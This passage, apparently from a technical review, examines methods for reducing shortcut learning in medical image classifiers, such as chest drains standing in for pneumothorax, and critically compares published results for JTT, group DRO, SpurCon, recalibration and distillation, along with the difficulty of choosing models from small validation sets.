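JTT lost 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. All six results from tuning on average accuracy are below standard training's 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. But the researchers had tuned standard training with group labels too, so the comparison doesn't show that the methods did harm.

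Tuning on average accuracy typically led to a weaker L2 penalty and more training epochs, and under these conditions the effect of the extra weight on the error set fades. Choosing the upweight factor by average accuracy also favours settings that undo the correction, because a factor of 1 turns JTT into standard training, which had higher average accuracy on Waterbirds (97.3% against 93.3%).

Alloula and colleagues ran a similar test on their four datasets, including the chest radiographs where a pacemaker is the shortcut for fluid around the lungs. They chose JTT's settings either by overall validation accuracy or by accuracy in various subgroups. The table gives AUROC on test data in which the shortcut is uninformative.

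| Dataset | Standard training | JTT, no group labels | JTT, aligned and conflicting cases known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiographs | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.791 |
| Celebrity portraits | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.943 |
| Online comments | 0.805 | 0.786 | 0.831 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.792 | 0.925 | 0.936 |

Without group labels, JTT clearly improved on standard training only for the digits, and the researchers attribute that success to the simplicity of the task. It beat standard training by only 0.005 on the portraits and did slightly worse on the radiographs and comments, where the differences were no larger than about the variation between training runs.

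More detailed labels did not always help. When the researchers chose settings by accuracy in all eight combinations of diagnosis, pacemaker and sex, AUROC on the chest radiographs was 0.682, well below that of standard training. A likely reason is that the smallest combination makes up 1.25% of the biased data, or at most about 40 of the 3,225 images, and a validation set would contain only some of those. Choosing by accuracy for each sex gave 0.791, the same as choosing by aligned and conflicting cases. Identical values recur throughout the results, which suggests that different criteria often picked the same few candidates, so some of the successes may be due to luck.

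### How many labelled validation images JTT needs

Liu and colleagues also repeated the tuning with smaller validation sets.

| Share of the validation set used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| all | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| one fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| one tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| one twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

The drop at one twentieth of the validation set is on Waterbirds, although the paper's caption places it on CelebA. One tenth of the Waterbirds validation set is 119 images, so one twentieth is about 60, of which perhaps seven show waterbirds on land. One twentieth of CelebA's is 993 images, probably including about nine blond men. The difference between seven and nine cases can hardly explain why results dropped only on Waterbirds. The three identical CelebA results suggest that the same settings were selected each time, in which case selecting them was easy on that dataset.

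These results are encouraging for a hospital, but limited. A random validation sample of 1,000 images from the example archive would contain about 20 undrained pneumothoraces and 18 healthy patients with drains, which is more conflicting cases than sufficed for CelebA. But someone would first have to suspect that drains were a shortcut. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that developers must know about the shortcut to define the groups, and leave open whether such methods can work when the groups are defined wrongly or not at all.

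### Worst-class accuracy

Worst-class accuracy would pick the right model from the first table. *Change is Hard* (2023), a comparison of methods for improving performance on weak subgroups, recommends it as a surprisingly effective criterion when there is no group information. It works in the running example because undrained pneumothoraces make up only 2% of all images but 20% of the pneumothoraces, so a model that misses them loses 20 points of accuracy among diseased patients.

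The criterion assumes that the shortcut fails more often within a class than the real signs of disease do. The drain rule detects 80% of pneumothoraces, so a model that detected only 75% from the lung would do worse by this criterion, even though it would find 150 of the 200 undrained cases and the drain rule would find none. If 95% of the pneumothoraces had drains, the drain rule would beat even a model that detected 90% from the lung.

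Lowering the cut-off causes another problem. The third model in the table raises a false alarm for every healthy patient with a drain, but these patients make up only 2% of the healthy class, so the model scores just 1.8 points below the lung-only model. Chance could easily reverse that gap in a validation set of ordinary size.

### Inferring the validation groups

Developers can also use a biased model's predictions in place of the missing group labels. Tsirigotis and colleagues do this in unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA). They start from a network that learned its features from images without labels, and use it to build a model that predicts the label mainly from the shortcut. While training the final model, they add a correction to its score $h_y(x)$ for each diagnosis $y$. Leaving out a setting that scales the correction, the adjusted score is

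$$h_y(x)+\ln \hat P(y\mid b),$$

where $b$ is the bias model's prediction for the image and $\hat P(y\mid b)$ is the frequency of diagnosis $y$ among training images with that prediction. If $b$ follows the drain, the correction favours pneumothorax by $\ln(800/180)\approx 1.5$ for patients with a drain and counts against it by $\ln(8820/200)\approx 3.8$ for those without. The correction already accounts for what the drain says about the diagnosis, so the final model has no need to learn it. Developers leave the correction out when they apply the model to new patients.

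For validation, they divide the images by diagnosis and by $b$ and give each resulting group equal weight. The result depends on what the bias model has learned:

| Model being judged | Group-balanced accuracy, $b$ follows the drain | Group-balanced accuracy, $b$ follows drain and lung |
|---|---|---|
| drain only | 50% | 57% |
| lung only | 90% | 64% |

In the second column, the bias model predicts disease only when it detects both a drain and air. The criterion still ranks the two models correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 7. Worst-group accuracy would be zero for both models, because they misclassify everyone in one of the groups, the 18 healthy patients who have a drain and in whom the bias model wrongly detects air. Tsirigotis and colleagues report results that match or beat those of methods tuned with group labels, but their benchmarks were not hospital archives.

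Cross-risk minimisation (XRM), as Garg and colleagues describe it, trains twin networks on separate halves of the training data and infers groups from the confident mistakes each makes on the other's half. Neither network can have memorised images it never trained on, so stopping at the right moment matters less than in JTT. The twins can also classify the validation images to provide groups for tuning. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (2024) claims that methods trained with these groups reach the same worst-group accuracy as they would with human annotations.

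XRM assumes that confident mistakes come from the shortcut, but wrong labels cause them too. If 2% of the diagnoses are wrong, 47% of the images recorded as "pneumothorax, no drain" actually show healthy patients. The lung-only model's measured accuracy in that group would be about 52% instead of 90%, because the model is counted as wrong whenever it correctly calls one of these patients healthy.

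### Pseudo-group accuracy

Garg and colleagues build the inferred groups into the classifier. Their neural classification tree starts with one branch for each label. After a round of training, images that the model classified correctly go to an "easy" sub-branch and the others to a "hard" one. The model then learns to predict the sub-branch as well as the label, and the process can repeat. On Waterbirds, 82% of the landbirds on water went to a hard sub-branch, as did 73% of the blond men in CelebA. In the skin lesion data, only 47% of the benign lesions without a coloured patch went to one.

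The researchers had to decide how many times to split the tree. They divide the validation images according to the sub-branch that the model predicts for them, four groups in a task with two labels, and call the lowest accuracy among these groups the pseudo worst-group accuracy. They accept a deeper tree if this figure stays above

$$p^{*}-1.96\sqrt{\frac{p^{*}(1-p^{*})}{n}},$$

where $p^{*}$ is the best value so far and $n$ the number of images in the worst group. At a $p^{*}$ of 85% and 50 images, a deeper tree may score up to 10 points lower and still pass.

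Garg and colleagues found that pseudo worst-group accuracy followed true worst-group accuracy closely on their benchmarks. But the groups come from the predictions of the model being tested, so the measure can be too high when the model fails to recognise hard cases. Suppose the tree sends no validation image to a hard branch and classifies each image by whether it shows a drain. One group then contains all 200 pneumothoraces without drains and the 8,820 healthy patients without drains, and accuracy in that group is 97.8%. The other contains the 800 pneumothoraces with drains and the 180 healthy patients with drains, and accuracy there is 81.6%. The pseudo worst-group accuracy is therefore 81.6%, although the true worst-group accuracy is zero.

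A second shortcut produces misleading groups in every method that infers them from a biased model. In the portable-scanner example, the first model correctly classified 150 undrained pneumothoraces because of the scanner. Grouping validation cases by that model's predictions would put these 150 with the 800 drained ones. A final model could miss all 150 and still have an accuracy of 84% in that group.

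### When the validation set has two conflicting cases

Correct group labels do not make selection reliable if very few conflicting cases have them. Delzer and Bender studied this with four kinds of images: artificial squares, smiling faces with a watermark, blond and non-blond celebrities, and tissue slides from Camelyon17. The slides came from two hospitals whose stains differed in colour, and the task was to detect breast cancer that had spread. They built two versions of each dataset, with 800 training and 200 validation images. Each conflicting group had eight training images and only two validation images. A ninth dataset, of ovarian follicles, kept its natural proportions. The task was to tell growing follicles from immature ones, and follicle size was the shortcut.

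The researchers selected models by average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies in the four groups. With two images in a group, a single image changes that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average by 12.5. A model that is right on 30% of a conflicting group has a 9% chance of classifying both images correctly, so a search over 50 such models would find four or five with a perfect score. A model that is right on 80% of the group would misclassify at least one of the two images 36% of the time.

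Two of the tested methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, needed large searches over settings, including which layer of the network to use. Both methods find the direction in that layer's features that separates images with the shortcut from images without it. P-ClArC removes this direction from the features, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it. On one version of the blond celebrity data, P-ClArC did best on test images at layer 6, but validation accuracy was highest at layer 1, so the researchers selected a worse model. On the follicle data, the selected P-ClArC model had a test accuracy of 76.6%. Another candidate, which differed only in how it calculated the direction, would have reached 81.1%.

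Delzer and Bender then repeated the experiments without the true group labels. They inferred labels with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which clusters images by heatmaps of the regions the network relied on. The table gives average group accuracy on test images. For the squares and smiling faces, the results are from the version with two conflicting groups.

| Dataset and method | Before correction | True group labels | Inferred group labels |
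|---|---|---|---|
| Follicles, group DRO | 72.5% | 79.2% | 73.5% |
| Follicles, P-ClArC | 72.5% | 76.6% | 78.3% |
| Follicles, RR-ClArC | 72.5% | 79.8% | 68.8% |
| Smiling faces, RR-ClArC | 51.3% | 68.7% | 57.0% |
| Squares, RR-ClArC | 51.1% | 79.6% | 86.8% |

The inferred labels for the squares were almost identical to the true ones, so RR-ClArC's seven-point advantage with the inferred labels is probably due to chance. The labels for the smiling faces were poor, and only 20% of the images SpRAy assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. Even so, one of the 20 best-ranked candidates was about as good as the model selected with true labels. Training had produced a suitable model, but the researchers failed to pick it because the validation labels were wrong.

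The study did not include JTT, which has about as many settings to tune as the methods that did poorly. A hospital with a handful of conflicting validation cases should therefore expect similar trouble with JTT. Trying fewer combinations of settings reduces the risk. Delzer and Bender suggest that group DRO gave steadier results than RR-ClArC partly because it had little to tune.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) did best overall, with the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, and it uses no group labels. An image generator changes each picture just enough to reverse the model's answer, and an expert judges whether the true class has changed too. If it has not, the model was reacting to something else, and CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label. CFKD chooses the final model using feedback accuracy, the share of alterations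 that the expert accepts as real changes of class.

There are some reasons for caution about CFKD's lead. Bender helped create the method, and the expert in these experiments was a second network trained on data without the shortcut, which a hospital would not have. On one version of Camelyon17, CFKD did not change average group accuracy (75.4%) and reduced worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could not find the cause because they lacked the pathology training to judge whether the altered slides were realistic.

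### Testing whether the shortcut remains

After choosing a model, developers still need to check whether it uses the shortcut. They can cover the part of the image where the disease would be visible. If the model can still tell diseased from healthy patients, it must be using something outside that area. This test works well for shortcuts such as a ruler beside a mole or a letter in the corner of a radiograph. It works less well for chest drains, because the tube runs into the space around the lung and the mask would hide part of it. The outline of a mask can also reveal the size of a lesion, so the masks should be the same size and shape in every image.

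A developer can test reliance on an artefact more directly by editing it into or out of an image, such as by adding a drain to a radiograph, and comparing the model's scores before and after. In the running example, a final model trained with an upweight factor of 5 is right in 90% of cases in every group, so worst-group accuracy does not reveal that it relies on drains. But for a patient with visible air, adding a drain would raise its score from 51% to 89%. With a factor of 14, the score would be 74% with or without the drain.

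The opposite edit adds a disease to a normal radiograph, as Cooke and colleagues did with RoentMod. To test for the drain shortcut, a developer would add a pneumothorax without a drain and check whether the model detects it. Either edit can change more than intended, as when RoentMod enlarged the heart. A control edit of similar size, such as a line outside the body, helps separate the effect of the drain from the effect of editing.

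Tests of the network's internal features, such as those in Cajas and colleagues' toolkit, ShortKit-ML, can show that the features encode the drain but not that the model uses it. These tests can't show whether methods that retrain only the last layer, such as AFR and DFR, have worked, because the features stay the same and the result will be identical before and after the correction.

A related measure used in RR-ClArC does take the last layer into account. Suppose a developer has some pneumothorax images with drains and some without. The difference between the average features of the two sets gives a direction $v$ that stands for the drain. The model's sensitivity to it is

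$$S=\nabla_a f(a)\cdot v,$$

where $a$ is the list of features for an image and $f(a)$ the score that the rest of the network calculates from them. A value near zero means that a small change in the drain direction hardly affects the score. Both sets must have the same diagnosis, since otherwise $v$ would also contain signs of the disease. The measure is only as good as the direction, which a few unrepresentative images can distort.

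All of these tests except masking require someone to name the artefact first. Clustering heatmaps can reveal one that nobody suspected. In Camelyon17, Delzer and Bender were looking for the colour difference between hospitals, but SpRAy grouped slides with a black bar across them, which happened to occur only among healthy tissue. In the celebrity data, it separated images by background colour instead of gender. As these results also show, a conspicuous artefact can hide one that matters more.

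### How large a hand-labelled test set has to be

The most direct check is to label the shortcut by hand in a set of test images and measure accuracy in each group. The main difficulty is sampling error. For a measured accuracy $p$ in a group of $n$ cases, an approximate 95% interval is

$$p\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a model's measured accuracy is 80% on 50 cases, the margin of error is about 11 points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be from 69% to 91%.

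| Cases in the group | 95% interval at 80% accuracy | Pneumothorax images to check for drains |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±18 points | 100 |
| 50 | ±11 points | 250 |
| 100 | ±8 points | 500 |
| 200 | ±6 points | 1,000 |

The last column assumes that the cases are undrained pneumothoraces, which make up a fifth of all pneumothoraces in the running example. Healthy patients with drains are much harder to find, since only one in 50 healthy patients has one. Collecting 50 of them would mean looking at about 2,500 images. Searching the radiology reports for the word "drain" or similar terms would be faster, but could miss patients whose reports don't mention one.

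Comparing two models on the same images is more precise than comparing their separate confidence intervals, because only the images on which they disagree matter. Suppose a standard model detects 35 of 50 undrained pneumothoraces and a two-stage model detects 41. If the two-stage model corrects nine of the standard model's mistakes and makes three new ones, two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time, so an improvement of 12 percentage points on 50 cases is not strong evidence that the two-stage model is better.

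Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low in small samples, because it is the minimum of several noisy estimates. If a model's true accuracy were 80% in all four groups and each had 50 test cases, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 74%. But selecting the best of many candidate models makes the selected one look better than it is, so the final test needs images that played no part in the selection.

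This forces a trade-off, since the archive has only 200 undrained pneumothoraces. If 50 go into the test set and 50 into the validation set, the two-stage method has 100 left to learn from, and each evaluation still has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Collecting more of these cases, perhaps from other hospitals, would improve both training and testing.

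## What the methods achieve on medical images

There is less evidence on diagnostic images than on pictures of birds and portraits, and it is harder to compare because research groups build the shortcut into their data in different ways. Some select training images so that an existing artefact nearly always accompanies the disease, while others add an artificial mark. They also differ in how much information about the artefact they give each method, from none to a label for every image.

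### JTT compared with standard training

In the pacemaker experiment by Alloula and colleagues, JTT without group labels did no better than standard training. Garg and colleagues got a worse result with JTT on skin lesions, even though they used group labels for validation. They trained on 19,124 images from the ISIC collection, where the coloured patches on benign lesions are a natural shortcut, and tested on 2,392. The table gives AUROC.

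| Method | Artefact labels used | All images | Images without a patch | Lesions that needed a biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | training, validation | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.875 |
| JTT | validation | 0.892 | 0.862 | 0.827 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | validation | 0.951 | 0.915 | 0.870 |
| EIIL | validation | 0.958 | 0.921 | 0.877 |
| DFR | validation | 0.957 | 0.922 | 0.876 |
| Standard training | none | 0.957 | 0.922 | 0.875 |
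| GEORGE | none | 0.927 | 0.912 | 0.876 |
| Neural classification tree | none | 0.959 | 0.924 | 0.880 |

Garg and colleagues ran JTT themselves but took the figures for standard training, group DRO and GEORGE from earlier papers. Their own runs of EIIL and DFR matched standard training, though, so a weaker set-up is unlikely to fully explain why JTT did worse. A likelier reason is that the first model's mistakes include many lesions that are hard to diagnose.

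The neural classification tree, their own method, leads by 0.001 on the full test set. If malignant lesions are as common in the test set as in the training set, there are about 230 of them, and sampling error alone could move an AUROC by about 0.02 in either direction. Most of the differences in the table are therefore within sampling error. The benchmark also has no group of malignant lesions with a patch, so it cannot be used to measure the main danger of this shortcut.

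In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) added a mark to CheXpert radiographs as the shortcut, either faint noise over the whole image or a small square. They used 2,914 radiographs for training, half of them with pneumothorax, and 900 for testing. They measured how much higher a model's detection rate was in aligned patients than in conflicting ones. A gap of 0 means the mark makes no difference, and a gap of 1 means the model finds every aligned case and no conflicting one. At a link strength of 100%, the mark would identify the disease perfectly.

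| Added mark | Link in training | Standard training | Group DRO | JTT | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 95% | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| Square, fixed place | 95% | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Square, random place | 95% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Noise | 75% | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Square, fixed place | 75% | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Square, random place | 75% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

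JTT narrowed the gap for squares in three of the four cases but never for noise. However, the researchers used the settings its developers recommend and did not tune them for these images. Group DRO, which needs group labels for training, did about as badly, and both methods depend on strong regularisation or well-timed stopping. The results are therefore probably better evidence about untuned JTT than about the best it could do. The last column shows results for the researchers' own method, which trains the model with the help of a small set of clean images.

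### What forty labelled images can do

In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared JTT with methods that use limited information about the artefact. Their first task was to tell pneumothorax from normal radiographs in 36,679 CheXpert images, with any visible medical device as the shortcut. In the training and validation data, 96% of pneumothorax images and 1% of normal ones show a device. The test set has 416 normal images with a device and 416 without, and 844 pneumothorax images with a device and 803 without.

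CheXpert records whether a device is present, but the researchers set this record aside until the final test. They labelled ten images from each group by hand, 40 in all, and used them to label the rest. BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained on biomedical images and their captions, turns each image into a list $z$ of 512 numbers. For each value $s$ of the shortcut (device or no device), they average the lists of the $N=20$ labelled images:

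$$\mu^{(s)}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_i^{(s)}$$

Every other image gets the label whose average it resembles more, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$\hat s=\arg\max_{s}\ \frac{z\cdot\mu^{(s)}}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert\mu^{(s)}\rVert}$$

Each average uses 20 images, half with the disease and half without, so the disease should largely cancel out of the comparison. The method requires no training and identified devices in CheXpert with an AUROC of 0.973.

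Collecting forty labels requires checking more than forty images, because somebody has to find the rare cases first. In the running example, finding ten healthy patients with drains would mean checking about 500 images.

The simplest use of the estimated labels is to fit a logistic regression to BiomedCLIP's output and weight each image by the inverse of its group's size. SpurCon puts a small trainable network between the encoder and the regression. Its contrastive loss pulls together images with the same diagnosis:

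$$L=\sum_i\sum_{k=1}^{3}-\frac{\alpha_k}{|P_k(i)|}\sum_{p\in P_k(i)}\ell_{i,p}$$

Here $\ell_{i,p}$ rises as images $i$ and $p$ become more similar relative to the other images in the batch. $P_k(i)$ is one of three sets of partners for image $i$. Images of the same patient get a weight $\alpha_k$ of 4 if they have the opposite device status and 2 if they have the same status, and images of other patients get 1. If a patient with a pneumothorax had one radiograph before the drain went in and another afterwards, the network learns to represent the two almost identically.

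The second task was to recognise malignant skin lesions in 32,692 images from ISIC 2020, with a ruler in the picture as the shortcut.

| Method | CheXpert: worst group | Average | AUROC | ISIC 2020: worst group | Average | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, unweighted | 35.6% | 63.9% | 0.690 | 0% | 98.2% | 0.863 |
| Regression, weighted | 71.0% | 80.0% | 0.888 | 58.6% | 74.8% | 0.835 |
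| SpurCon | 73.0% | 80.7% | 0.889 | 65.0% | 80.3% | 0.848 |
| JTT | 57.3% | 71.1% | 0.787 | 51.0% | 91.4% | 0.872 |
| DFR | 58.6% | 69.3% | 0.755 | 26.9% | 61.2% | 0.858 |

JTT's figures are not comparable with those in the first three rows, because the researchers used a ResNet-50 pretrained only on everyday photographs for JTT and DFR, and an encoder pretrained on medical images for the other methods. The paper also gives no result for a ResNet-50 with standard training, so it doesn't show how much JTT improved on standard training.

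The first three rows share an encoder. On CheXpert, weighting by estimated device labels raised worst-group accuracy by 35 points, and SpurCon's extra network added two more points. That second gain is within the margin of error, which is three to four points for groups of 416 to 844 test images. Most of SpurCon's gain on these radiographs therefore comes from the labels and the weights.

The unweighted regression looks suspiciously weak, though. Nadir and colleagues also averaged the groups' accuracies in proportion to each group's share of the training data, where 97% of cases are aligned. By that measure, the unweighted regression scored 75.9% and the weighted one 84.4%. Predicting from the device alone would have scored 97%, and standard training should favour that rule. Something besides the device must have held the unweighted regression back, and part of the 35-point gain may come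 from fixing that.

The 0% on ISIC 2020 is easier to explain, because only 1.8% of the test images are malignant and calling every lesion benign gives an average accuracy of exactly 98.2%. Rulers explain little of it, since they appear beside 24% of malignant and 13% of benign lesions in the training and validation data, a weak link compared with the one between devices and pneumothorax. The unweighted regression ranked lesions slightly better than SpurCon, with an AUROC of 0.863 against 0.848. A lower cut-off would probably have found many of the missed cancers without ruler labels.

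The same effect may explain JTT's 51.0%, because its error set tends to contain the rare label. JTT's ranking was the best of the five. At the reported accuracies, JTT misclassified about 550 of the 6,345 test images and SpurCon about 1,250, mostly through false alarms.

The ISIC comparison also includes very few cancers. The test set contains 88 malignant lesions without a ruler and 27 with one, so one image changes the smallest group's accuracy by almost four percentage points. The weighted regression's worst-group accuracy of 58.6% must come from the benign lesions with rulers (366 of 625 correct), because no whole number of correct answers out of 27 or 88 rounds to it. Weighting had changed the weakest group from malignant lesions, where errors are missed cancers, to benign lesions, where errors are false alarms.

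Errors in the ruler labels also lower accuracy. The labels estimated from 40 hand-labelled images identified rulers with an AUROC of only 0.809. When the researchers corrupted a further 20% of these estimated labels, SpurCon's worst-group accuracy fell from 65.0% to 54.7%. Corrupting 20% of the hand labels instead lowered it only to 58.9%, probably because averaging over 20 images reduces the effect of some mistakes.

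### Correcting the scores instead of the model

Kina and Petersen use artefact labels after training. Standard training gives patients with a drain a high base rate of disease and patients without one a low base rate, and prevalence-equalised recalibration replaces both with a common rate. If $r$ is the model's score, $\pi_g$ the share of diseased patients among those with drain status $g$, and $\pi^*$ the common rate, the corrected score is

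$$f(r)=\frac{\dfrac{\pi^*}{\pi_g}\,r}{\dfrac{\pi^*}{\pi_g}\,r+\dfrac{1-\pi^*}{1-\pi_g}\,(1-r)}.$$

In the running example, $\pi_g$ is 81.6% with a drain and 2.2% without one. The table applies the formula to the best possible scores, with a common rate of 50%.

| Lung finding | Drain | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | yes | 97.6% | 90% |
| absent | yes | 33.1% | 10% |
| present | no | 16.9% | 90% |
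| absent | no | 0.3% | 10% |

The drain no longer affects the score. Choosing a different common rate would raise or lower all the corrected scores without changing their order. Real models' scores don't match disease frequencies this closely, so Kina and Petersen fit a separate calibration curve for each drain status on validation images, giving diseased and healthy patients equal total weight.

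They tested the method on CheXpert, using a training set of 2,307 radiographs in which 75% of pneumothoraces had a drain, as did 25% of the healthy patients. Drain labels were available for every image, though many came from a detector. The table gives AUROC before and after recalibration for a DenseNet trained in full and two frozen foundation encoders.

| Model | Trained by | Aligned, before | Conflicting, before | Aligned, after | Conflicting, after |
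|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | standard training | 0.995 | 0.226 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet | DFR | 0.806 | 0.452 | 0.720 | 0.590 |
| MedSigLIP | standard training | 0.893 | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.874 |
| MedSigLIP | DFR | 0.731 | 0.630 | 0.767 | 0.610 |
| MedImageInsight | standard training | 0.898 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.893 |
| MedImageInsight | DFR | 0.747 | 0.689 | 0.758 | 0.686 |

Recalibration raised the DenseNet's AUROC on conflicting cases from 0.23 to 0.73, well above what DFR achieved by retraining the last layer. JTT ranked behind both recalibration and CDAN, an adversarial method that discourages the network from encoding the drain. On a second collection, SIIM-ACR, recalibrated standard training again came first.

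Kina and Petersen conclude that the network had learned signs of the disease but weighted them badly against the drain. That seems right, but the jump to 0.73 overstates the benefit to a hospital looking for untreated patients. A calibration curve normally rises with the score, so it doesn't reorder patients with the same drain status. It changes only how patients with drains rank against patients without them, and the aligned and conflicting AUROCs consist entirely of such comparisons. The model is therefore no better than before at detecting a pneumothorax among patients without drains. The hospital does gain a score that means the same thing for everyone, so a single cut-off can work.

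The test sets are also very small, with 100 images each, or 25 per group, so a model with a true AUROC of 0.73 could easily score anywhere between 0.59 and 0.87. The paper's error ranges are much narrower because they measure variation between ten training runs tested on the same images. With both frozen encoders, the recalibrated AUROC is higher on conflicting cases than on aligned ones, whereas a model that ignored the drain should do equally well on both. Either the correction overshot and made the model treat the drain as evidence of health, or the conflicting cases in these test sets happened to be easier to classify.

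Recalibration requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. In the running example, if a detector wrongly reported a drain, an undrained patient with visible air, the kind of patient it matters most to catch, would score 4% instead of 90%. Kina and Petersen also propose an alternative that uses drain labels only during training. It adds a penalty to the loss when patients with the same diagnosis get different average scores depending on whether they have a drain. With MedImageInsight, the version that averages over the whole training set reached 0.773 on aligned cases, better than recalibration's 0.730, and 0.890 on conflicting cases, about the same as recalibration's 0.893.

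### When every training image has an artefact label

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* tests methods that know the shortcut for all training images. Disentanglement divides the network's features into a part $z_1$ that predicts the disease and a part $z_2$ that predicts the shortcut. The training loss then penalises any statistical dependence between the two:

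$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,D(z_1,z_2)$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the loss for predicting the disease and the shortcut, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $D$ measures dependence. $D$ can be distance correlation, which is zero only when the two parts are independent, or mutual information, which another network has to estimate during training.

The benchmark covers fluid around the lungs in CheXpert, with the patient's sex as the shortcut, and drusen (deposits under the retina) in retinal scans, with an artificial filter as the shortcut. The researchers selected or altered the training images so that 95% were aligned. They tested the models both on data where the shortcut and disease were uncorrelated and on data where the correlation was reversed. The table gives AUROC.

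| Method | Lung fluid, no correlation | Lung fluid, reversed | Drusen, no correlation | Drusen, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Rebalancing, which repeats images from the rarer groups, produced nearly all of the improvement on the radiographs. On the retinal scans, adding distance correlation helped further. Mutual information worked well without rebalancing, but training with it took 52 minutes on the radiographs, compared with two minutes for rebalancing.

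The features differed more between methods than the AUROCs did. A simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the disease part of the radiograph features with 85% accuracy after standard training, 67% after rebalancing and 54% after rebalancing with distance correlation, where 50% is chance. The network trained with rebalancing alone still held some information about sex but relied on it little. If a hospital later retrained the last layer on biased data, the shortcut could return more easily in this network than in the one also trained with distance correlation.

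All of these gains depended on a strong correlation. For drusen, they appeared only once the conditional prevalence in training reached about 90%, while several methods already helped for lung fluid at 70% to 85%. The benchmark did not include JTT, but rebalancing with true labels is a useful reference because JTT is designed to do something similar with inferred labels.

### Learning from a small clean set

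The distillation method of Boland and colleagues replaces labels for the whole archive with a small set of images free of the artefact. They train a teacher network on this set, a fifth of the data in their experiments, and then train a student network on the remaining, biased images. Small classifiers attached to the internal layers of both networks predict the disease from what each layer has computed so far. The student's loss is

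$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(p_i\,\|\,q_i\right),$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary logarithmic loss, $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the predictions at layer $i$ of the student and the teacher, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. A student that starts to rely on the square becomes confident at layers where the teacher is still unsure, and the second term penalises this.

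Matching the teacher's internal layers made the student much less dependent on the shortcut. With a fixed square that identified pneumothorax perfectly, the detection gap between aligned and conflicting patients was 0.08 when the student matched the teacher at five internal layers and 0.66 when it matched only the final output. Noise was the hardest mark to remove from the radiographs, perhaps because it also obscures fine texture in the lung. Even a model trained without any added marks had a gap of 0.13 on noisy test images.

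The developer still has to know the artefact to keep it out of the teacher's images, and there must be enough images without it. In the running example, a set free of drains could contain at most 200 pneumothoraces. The experiments also did not address real drains. The teacher's radiographs lacked the added marks, but those of pneumothorax patients may well have shown drains, and the teacher could have passed on that shortcut.

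In the only test here on images from another institution, Boland and colleagues applied models trained on CheXpert to 1,000 radiographs from MIMIC, half of them with pneumothorax. In the training data, an added mark identified the disease perfectly. Standard training gave AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.69, depending on the mark. Distillation gave 0.73 to 0.76, about the same as a model trained without the marks (0.74). The student model had learned something that carries over to another hospital. But the association between chest drains and pneumothorax also carries over, so the test cannot establish that the student had learned to recognize the collapsed lung itself.

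The researchers left JTT and group DRO out of this comparison because a perfect correlation leaves no conflicting cases for them to upweight. The other comparisons in this section use training and test images from the same collections, so they don't show how well JTT works at an unseen hospital. All of them are retrospective, and none measures what happens to patients when doctors use the corrected scores.

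### What the labels buy and what they cost

Labels for the artefact can help even if no training method uses them. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Patch-wise Tumor Classification on High-Resolution Multimodal Images*, Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025) divided large microscope images into small patches and trained a network to recognise patches containing tumour. Tumour patches mostly contain a lot of tissue, while many of the others are nearly all background, so the amount of tissue became a shortcut. Existing outlines of the tissue gave the amount for every patch, so nobody had to label it. The researchers called a patch "small-tissue" if tissue covered less than 10% of it, and repeated the experiment with a limit of 3%.

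| Training | Model chosen by | Worst group, 10% limit | Class average, 10% limit | Worst group, 3% limit | Class average, 3% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | class average | 63.8% | 93.5% | 48.9% | 93.5% |
| Standard | worst group | 73.5% | 92.3% | 69.5% | 92.9% |
| GERNE | worst group | 80.9% | 90.9% | 76.4% | 88.6% |

The training method GERNE compares the gradient from a biased batch of images with that from a more balanced batch, then moves the parameters further in the direction of the balanced one. Choosing a different standard model had already raised worst-group accuracy by 10 and 21 points at the two limits, while lowering class-average accuracy by about one point or less. GERNE raised worst-group accuracy by about seven more points at both limits, but lowered class-average accuracy by a further 1.4 and 4.3 points. Some of the remaining errors may be unrelated to the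 shortcut, since a patch with little tissue also contains little tumour to recognise.

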